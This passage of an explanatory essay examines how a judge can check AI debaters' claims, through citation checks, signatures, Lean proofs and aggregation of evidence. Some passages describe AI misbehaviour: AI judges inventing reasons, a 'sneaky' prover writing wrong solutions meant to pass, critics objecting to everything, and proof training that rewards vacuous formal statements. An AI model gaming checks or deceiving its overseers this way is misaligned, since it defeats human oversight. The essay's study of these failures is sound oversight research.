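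Neals (2025) explained what had happened in a letter to the federal courts' administrative office. A law student working as an intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission. The judge's staff normally put every draft through several reviews, including an automated citation check whose results his clerks verify. This draft went out by mistake before any of those reviews, and nothing stopped the unchecked ruling from becoming public.

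The company's lawyers had to compare the opinion with the cases it cited to find the errors. Given their list, Neals needed at most a day to confirm the mistakes and act. Debate is supposed to reduce the judge's work in the same way.

It worked because the company had lost the ruling and so had much more reason to examine it than the shareholders, who had won. By then, Above the Law reported, shareholders in a related lawsuit against another company had cited the opinion to support their own case. The ruling was real, so someone who checked only that it existed would have found nothing wrong.

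AI judges also invent support for their verdicts, as the gpt-oss judge did. If a judge has to write out its reasons, the losing debater could check those reasons before the verdict is used as a training reward. The loser has an incentive to find mistakes but would also object to sound verdicts, so someone would have to rule on the objections.

### Research tools that look things up

Some AI research tools search a collection of documents before writing an answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This should reduce the number of invented sources, because the tool can draw on real ones. But a 2025 audit by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that leading legal research tools of this kind hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%.

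Magesh and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated if it gets the law wrong or cites a source that does not support what it says, so the figure is not the share of sources that don't exist. A program that only looked up case names could approve many of these answers, because a real case may not support the claim it is cited for. The tools have probably changed since the audit.

### Five checks in order of cost

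The checks a judge needs for Alice's library report take very different amounts of time. The times below are assumptions for a moderately difficult source, and the following example uses them.

| Check | Who or what can do it | Assumed time by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | A program with a good catalogue | 5 minutes |
| Does it contain these words or figures? | A program with the full text | 10 minutes |
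| Does the passage mean what the debater says? | A careful reader | 45 minutes |
| Is the source reliable? | Someone who knows the subject | 2 hours |
| Has the debater left out contrary evidence? | An opponent, or a new search | No fixed limit |

It is easy to check whether a court ruling or journal article exists, because both have standard references. It is harder for a county library report that no catalogue lists, because a failed search does not prove that the report is fake. Finding a citation does not prove that a source exists either, since later documents may have copied a false one.

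Checking a source's **wording** requires the full text, which may be behind a paywall. With the text, a program can search for the quotation, as in the debates about stories. If Alice paraphrases instead, the program has no exact string to search for.

A Delaware case shows that a brief can misrepresent its sources without misquoting them. In January 2026, the defendants in *Leiske v. Kidd* told the court that the other side's brief contained invented quotations and false accounts of the law. The next day, the opposing lawyers admitted that they had used an AI tool without verifying its citations, and they filed a corrected brief. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the lawyers had removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases, so a program that looks for false quotations would have found none in the new brief. The defendants had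 to write to the court again.

A language model could compare a description with the ruling and flag a mismatch. But AI judges often got this kind of judgment wrong in the experiments, so the result is less certain than that of a text search.

Judging a source's reliability often requires knowledge that isn't in the source. The Brazilian wastewater study, for example, looked like any other until someone asked which mutations the sample contained.

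A search for **omitted evidence** has no natural stopping point. In the COVID-19 debate, Miller already knew how the WHO investigation had ended, so he could supply the missing outcome immediately. Without a debater who knew this, a judge would have to search until further searching seemed pointless, and could still miss the report that mattered.

### Signed records of origin

A digital signature can make the first two checks more reliable. The county library service could compute a short code from its report and sign the code with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the file and that it hasn't changed since. If Alice altered 2% to 12%, the check would fail.

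The judge still has to know that the key belongs to the library service, usually by relying on an organisation that vouches for it. A missing signature proves little, because most genuine documents have none. A signature shows where a file came from, but not whether its contents are true. If the court had signed the *CorMedix* opinion on 30 June, the signature would have been valid despite the invented quotations. It would still have been valid after the withdrawal, so a reader would also have needed to check the opinion's current status.

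Signatures are more useful for photographs, recordings and raw data, where tampering is a common concern. For the library report, the harder questions are how staff counted the loans and which branches they chose, and a signature does not help with either.

### Thirty citations

Suppose six of the 30 citations in Alice's case are faulty. That rate, one in five, is within the range Magesh and colleagues found for whole answers. Bob disputes eight citations, including five of the six faulty ones. Two of his objections are about existence or wording, four about context, and two about reliability. Checking one citation completely takes three hours, not counting any search for omitted evidence.

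| What the judge checks | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 citations | 30 × 3 | 90 |
| The eight disputed citations | 8 × 3 | 24 |
| Only disputed readings, after software has confirmed sources and wording | (4 × ¾) + (2 × 2) | 7 |

Software accounts for a small part of the time saved. If the judge still read everything, a program that confirmed that all 30 sources exist and are quoted correctly would save 15 minutes on each, or 7.5 of the 90 hours. Most of the reduction comes from Bob. He doesn't dispute 22 of the citations, and he states his objection to each of the others, so the judge doesn't have to assess a source's reliability when the argument is about one sentence in it.

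Somebody still has to examine all 30. A human Bob working at the judge's speed would need 90 hours, so delegation would save the judge's time but increase the total time spent. Delegation makes sense with AI debaters because the judge's hours are then the scarce resource.

Bob also missed one faulty citation. Checking three of the 22 undisputed citations at random would take the judge nine more hours and have a 14% chance of finding it. As with random checks of cited papers, this is worth doing mainly when Alice's conclusion could still hold with one bad source. If her conclusion depends on a single citation, the judge should check that one first, whether or not Bob disputes it.

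The total depends most on how long the reliability disputes take. If each of the two takes 20 hours instead of two, the last method needs 43 hours instead of seven. For a question like the origin of COVID-19, where specialists still disagree about papers published in 2022, even 20 hours may be too few.

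## Formal proof: what checking every step requires and leaves out

A judge who checks only the citations Bob disputes will miss any fault that Bob misses. Mathematicians can avoid this problem by writing an argument in a formal language, which lets a program check every step, however long the argument is. Some critics of debate think that a judge needs this level of checking, and can trust a debate only to the extent that it resembles a formal proof.

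### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a language where every symbol has an exact meaning. Lean is a widely used one, and Isabelle and HOL Light are older. The author supplies definitions, a statement and a proof. Suppose the statement is that the sum of two even numbers is even, and the author has defined a number as even if it equals k + k for some whole number k. The proof goes like this:

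1. Since a is even, a = k + k for some k.
2. Since b is even, b = m + m for some m.
3. So a + b = (k + k) + (m + m).
4. Rearranging gives a + b = (k + m) + (k + m).
5. So a + b is even, because it equals k + m added to itself.

A textbook would probably skip step 4. In Lean, that step has to use rules for rearranging sums, and Lean's library contains proofs of those rules. A small program called the kernel checks every step against a short list of logical rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks one.

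Authors rarely write all this detail by hand. Other programs, including AI models, can search for the missing steps. Those programs don't have to be reliable, because the kernel checks every proof in the same way, even one from a system that is trying to cheat.

Authors can still leave gaps in a Lean proof by writing "sorry" in place of a missing step or by assuming an unproved statement as an axiom, but a user can easily search for both. When OpenAI published proofs of ten long-open problems in August 2026, the files contained no "sorry", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026). A mistake in the kernel would be more serious. Lean has had at least one "soundness bug", a fault that could let it accept a proof of something false, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions. Checking the proof again with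 a separately written program is a good defence, since the second program is unlikely to have the same fault.

### From eleven years to seventeen hours

In 1611, Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal balls fills more space than the pyramid greengrocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with hundreds of pages of argument and a large amount of computer calculation. Twelve referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99% certain it was right but could not certify the calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* published it in 2005.

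Hales wanted more than 99% certainty, so in 2003 he started a project to formalise his whole proof of the Kepler conjecture. His team finished in August 2014, and Hales and 21 co-authors describe the result in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2017). Checking one group of inequalities took about 5,000 hours of processor time.

Formal proofs are also longer than ordinary ones. Researchers call the ratio of the two lengths the de Bruijn factor, after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn. Around 2000, Freek Wiedijk compressed both texts to remove repetition and measured a factor of about four. The labour was a bigger obstacle than the length. A common estimate at the time was a week to formalise each textbook page.

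AI has removed most of that labour. OpenAI says its model GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to formalise and verify a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*). Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. Huxiu's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026) reports that a mathematician found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's model Claude in November 2026, and that a program has checked all of its roughly 17 million lines.

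These proofs are far longer than expected from Wiedijk's ratio. The original papers proving Fermat's Last Theorem filled about 130 journal pages, so Anthropic's version has about 100,000 lines for each page. This figure overstates the difference, because the papers could cite earlier theorems that the formal version had to prove. But an AI system that writes thousands of lines a minute also has much less reason than people did to keep formal proofs short.

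Length also makes the check harder to run. The Next Web points out that anyone can machine-check a Lean proof, so nobody has to take the company's word for it. But when Anthropic asked Xena's writer to look at the Fermat proof, the writer's own computer ran out of memory. The writer declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which could handle it.

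### Proving something else

The kernel checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to check that the statement means what the author says it means.

Xena gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. A straightforward way to write this in Lean takes two lines, but the resulting statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement, though nobody could prove it.

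A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the author accidentally wrote that n must be both at least 3 and less than 3. No such number exists, so the statement would be true whatever it claimed about n, and Lean would accept a very short proof. Training an AI system to produce accepted proofs would reward it for choosing statements like this.

In these examples, anyone who knows Lean could spot the error by reading a few lines. Checking a statement in modern mathematics often requires reading far more. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, which is still unproved, relies on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what that proof establishes.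 Xena reports that its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most complicated of these definitions.

According to Xena, the proof itself is the best evidence that the statement is right. If one of the groups on the list were defined wrongly, the list would probably be incomplete and could not be proved complete. This reasoning is less reassuring about mistakes that weaken a statement, because a weaker statement is easier to prove.

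Sometimes the formal statement isn't meant to match the main result. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, fewer than half of them with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who heard that the paper "comes with a Lean proof" could easily assume that the code proves the conjecture.

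Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of mathematics that AI systems have formalised, warns that people still need to check whether the formal statements are faithful to the originals. The judge in the library debate faces the same problem when a report is genuine but does not contain the finding Alice attributes to it.

### The Yang–Mills committee

The best-documented case is OpenAI's proof, announced in October 2026, that "pure" quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Yang–Mills theory is the mathematics behind the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. The pure theory contains the carriers of the force but no matter. Physicists have relied on quantum Yang–Mills theory for decades without a proof that it is well defined. The result is half of a problem for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The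 other half, about the minimum energy of the theory's particles, remained open.

OpenAI gave the proof to five physicists and mathematicians: Michael Douglas, David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. It came as Lean code and 1,147 pages of ordinary mathematics. At the old rate of a week per page, one person would have needed more than 20 years to formalise it.

The machine had already checked the steps, so the committee examined the statement being proved. In a 3 November update in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said they were checking that the definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and that the Lean version agreed with the written one. Lausson (2026) reports in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* that the proof appeared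 on GitHub a week later with a part still missing.

On 25 November, Douglas and colleagues reported that a computer can settle whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI had offered a formal theorem as the test of its claim, but the committee found it "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory in question was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

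A valid theorem can be too weak. Suppose the formal statement said only that some quantum field theory exists in four dimensions and obeys the usual axioms. The easiest such theory, in which particles never affect one another, would satisfy the statement, but it is not Yang–Mills theory. Before joining the committee, Michael Douglas helped to formalise a proof that this theory obeys one version of the axioms. *Formalization of QFT* (Douglas, Hoback and colleagues, 2026) presents this work as a proof of concept. To rule out the non-interacting theory, the statement has to connect the theory it describes to the Yang–Mills equations.

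An opponent could do some of this work in a debate. If Alice offered the weaker statement, Bob would only have to name the theory of non-interacting particles. The judge could then see, without reading the proof, that the statement allows too much, but would need to know enough physics to recognize that the two theories differ. Bob would have a harder time with a flaw as slight as the one the committee found.

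The committee also judged that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the proof builds on. Lean cannot check this, because a proof's validity does not depend on who had the idea.

The formal proof still needed experts, but it let five people spend about a month on definitions and tests, whereas the Kepler referees had spent years on an argument they could not certify. The comparison is rough because the two proofs have little in common apart from their size, but expert attention was the limiting resource in both cases.

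### A counterexample that takes minutes to check

Some mathematical claims can be checked without a committee or a million lines of code. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using polynomials, which are formulas that use only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space near each point. If it is a constant other than zero, the map can be undone close to any point. The conjecture was that other polynomials could then undo the map everywhere.

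In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture on the social network X. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts that Alpöge found it with Claude Fable 5. The counterexample is a map given by three formulas. To check it, one computes the Jacobian determinant, confirms that it is constant, and finds two different points that the map sends to the same place. No formula can undo such a map, because it would have to return two different points for the same input.

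A few lines of ordinary mathematical software are enough to check the counterexample, and Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* includes them. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the map in Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement. Other people published Lean checks the same day. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, that the example is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

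A judge can accept an answer like this without an opponent and without knowing how the AI system found it. This fits the pattern complexity theorists call NP, where a solution may be hard to find but is easy to check. The Yang–Mills result is also an existence claim, but the object is an infinite mathematical structure, and showing that it has the right properties takes most of the 1,147 pages. If the Jacobian conjecture had been true, three formulas could not have proved it, because a proof would have had to cover every possible map.

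### Proofs that nobody has formalised

Most mathematical arguments still exist only in ordinary language, so people still have to check them by reading. OpenAI has retracted three of its 722 papers because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code. According to Harvard FAS, the mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid told an audience that one of the main findings from the second round of First Proof, a test of AI on research problems, was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

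An expert may care more about understanding a proof than checking its steps. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses an AI proof that starts from Yuen's own earlier paper. Checking the calculations might take an afternoon, but they would not explain why anyone would have thought of the approach or what else the approach could prove. A judge who only has to decide whether the theorem is true does not need that explanation.

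AI models can grade ordinary proofs, but they can make mistakes. Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to list the flaws it finds in a proof and then give a score. A rigorous proof gets 1, a sound one with small gaps gets 0.5, and one with a fatal error gets 0. The grader could give the right score but invent the flaws, so they trained another model to check whether the flaws were real. They used rewards from the grader to train a model to write better proofs, and it eventually scored 118 out of 120 on a set of problems from the Putnam, a difficult university competition.

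Li and colleagues call this method debate-like because one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. It differs from debate in how the critic is rewarded. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues rewarded their critics for winning, and the critics ended up objecting to almost everything. Shao and colleagues rewarded theirs for agreeing with human experts' scores and penalised invented flaws, so they needed experts to grade proofs at the start.

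*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner et al., 2024) describes an earlier, simpler contest. A "helpful" prover wrote correct solutions to school mathematics problems, a "sneaky" one wrote wrong solutions meant to look right, and a much smaller model, the verifier, learned to tell them apart with the help of the correct answers. The provers never replied to each other. Over several rounds of training, the verifier became harder to fool. People with little time also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. A developer would therefore have to know which prover had written a solution before showing it to anyone.

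### Does the transcript have to be a proof?

A debate transcript does not itself have to be a formal proof, though the claim that a debate must resemble one can have other meanings.

In the debate about the primes below 100, suppose Alice gives the correct total, 25, and Bob narrows the dispute to whether 97 is prime. The judge confirms that it is and rules for Alice. The transcript proves that a few sums add up and that 97 is prime, but contains almost nothing about the other numbers. The judge has reason to believe the total only because Bob was looking for a false count and would have led the judge to any he found.

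Even a transcript in which Bob wins may not prove that Alice's answer is wrong. If Alice counts 26 primes and the dispute ends at her claim that 91 is prime, the judge has proof that this claim is false. Her total could still be right, because she might also have missed a prime somewhere else.

A formal proof contains all its evidence in the text, so it would convince a reader who didn't know who wrote it or whether anyone had objected. A debate transcript, by contrast, loses much of its value if the reader learns that Alice's opponent, Bob, was incompetent or wanted her to win.

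### Does a complete argument have to exist?

A more plausible version of the claim is that a complete, checkable argument must exist, even if the judge inspects only one path through it. This is close to true for the theoretical guarantees, because Alice can be sure of winning only if she has a correct answer to every question Bob might ask. In the primes debate, those answers come from a list that marks each number below 100 as prime or not.

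A debate doesn't require anyone to write down the whole argument. The original theory allows a debate about the primes below 2²⁰⁰ if the debaters have unlimited computing power, even though nobody could write that argument out in full. If their computing power is limited, Alice must be able to produce the argument piece by piece when Bob asks.

The debaters must also agree on a rule for how the parts of a claim fit together. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, this rule may exclude a valid way of dividing up a claim because people would find it hard to verify, and a debater who proposes such a division loses immediately. Lean similarly rejects a true theorem if the proof skips a step.

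However, the smallest pieces of this argument are human judgments, such as whether a published study is sound. So the theory requires a complete argument with agreed rules, but not a formal proof. Debates can also help without a complete argument. In the experiments with stories, the two debaters had never worked one out for either answer. Hearing them still helped people judge better, but it didn't guarantee a correct judgment.

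### How small errors add up

The claim could also mean that every step must be as certain as a step in a formal proof. Whether the steps need to be that certain depends on how they support the conclusion.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of them necessary, and the judge has a 1% chance of misjudging each. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that the judge gets every step right is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

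So a judge who is 99% reliable on single steps would get through the whole argument without a mistake only 37% of the time. To reach 95%, the judge could misjudge at most about one step in 2,000.

| Necessary steps | 1% error per step | 0.1% error per step | 0.01% error per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

Formal proofs can be very long because the kernel almost never makes a mistake. A person who misjudged one line in a million would have about a 1 in 24 million chance of checking 17 million lines without a mistake.

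A debate reduces the number of steps the judge has to assess. If Bob points to one step out of 100, the judge makes one decision and has a 1% chance of getting it wrong. But if the judge's mistakes are systematic, Bob can look for a step that the judge always gets wrong. If each step has a 1% chance of being one, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 100 is, and Bob could then use it to defeat an entirely correct argument.

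### Long chains and independent support

The 37% also depends on the mistakes being independent. Sensitivity measures how easily a few wrong subclaims overturn a conclusion, whether or not the mistakes are independent. For a chain of q necessary steps, it is exactly q.

Suppose each of the q steps has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of the separate chances, q × ε, so the sensitivity is at most q. It can't be lower, because if exactly one step is wrong and every step is equally likely to be the wrong one, each has only a 1/q chance of being wrong, but the chain always fails. An argument with 100 steps can therefore fail every time even if each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong.

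A majority vote is much less fragile. If 99 subclaims all support a conclusion, 50 must be wrong to reverse the majority, so the sensitivity is only about 2.

Suppose Alice's case for Sunday opening needs five premises, each 90% likely and independent of the others: that the report is genuine, that the 12% refers to loans, that the count was accurate, that the branches resemble this one, and that little has changed since. The probability that all five are true is about 59%. Explaining each premise in ten smaller steps would make the argument easier to follow, but it would not make the premises more likely to be true. Results from several other towns would strengthen her case more, because her conclusion could still hold if one of those results were wrong.

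Independent support can also make each step in a chain of reasoning more reliable. If three people judge each of the 100 steps independently, each with a 1% error rate, and the majority decides, the chance of getting every step right rises from 37% to about 97%. Sources have to be independent too. Five newspaper articles that repeat one press release provide almost no more evidence than the press release alone, so a judge who counts sources has to know where each one got its information.

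When a conclusion depends on a long chain of steps, each step needs something like the certainty of a formal proof. Much less certainty is enough when many separate pieces of evidence support the conclusion. This helps in debates about the world, where hardly any claim is as certain as a step in a proof checked by Lean.

### Premises about the world

Lean can prove that if this branch lends 50,000 books a year and Sunday opening would raise that by 12%, then opening on Sundays would bring lending to 56,000. But Lean cannot check whether either premise is true. Alice could enter both as axioms, and the kernel would accept the proof even if they were false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested that debaters prove their mathematical subclaims in Lean and debate the rest. In this example, Lean would check only the multiplication, and both premises would be left to the debate.

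Proof has the same limits in physics. The Yang–Mills proof shows that a theory is mathematically well defined, but only experiments can show that it describes real particles. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics and found mistakes in some of the human solutions. Those problems had definite answers that people had already calculated. Researchers say they have also used it to develop a new approach to quantum gravity, which is much harder to check because they have no experiment or program that could confirm it.

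Forecasts are harder still. A government may want to know whether a policy would do more good than harm, and a developer may want to know whether the next version of its AI system is safe to release. The answers depend on how millions of people would react and how other AI systems would behave. No debater could write out every step from today's facts to next year's outcome for a judge to inspect. A debate can at most produce a well-supported probability. If Alice says there is a 70% chance that loans will rise, a fall doesn't prove her wrong. Testing whether her probabilities are accurate takes many such forecasts, and the judge has to rule before the results are in.

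No later result can settle a question of value. Suppose everyone agrees that opening the library on Sundays would add 6,000 loans a year and that the staff would lose some of their weekends. Whether the extra loans are worth the lost weekends depends on how much the town cares about each. A formal proof could help in a limited way, for example by showing that the library cannot open every day, give each employee two days off a week and keep its present staff all at the same time. The council would then know that it had to give up one of these aims, but it would still have to choose which.
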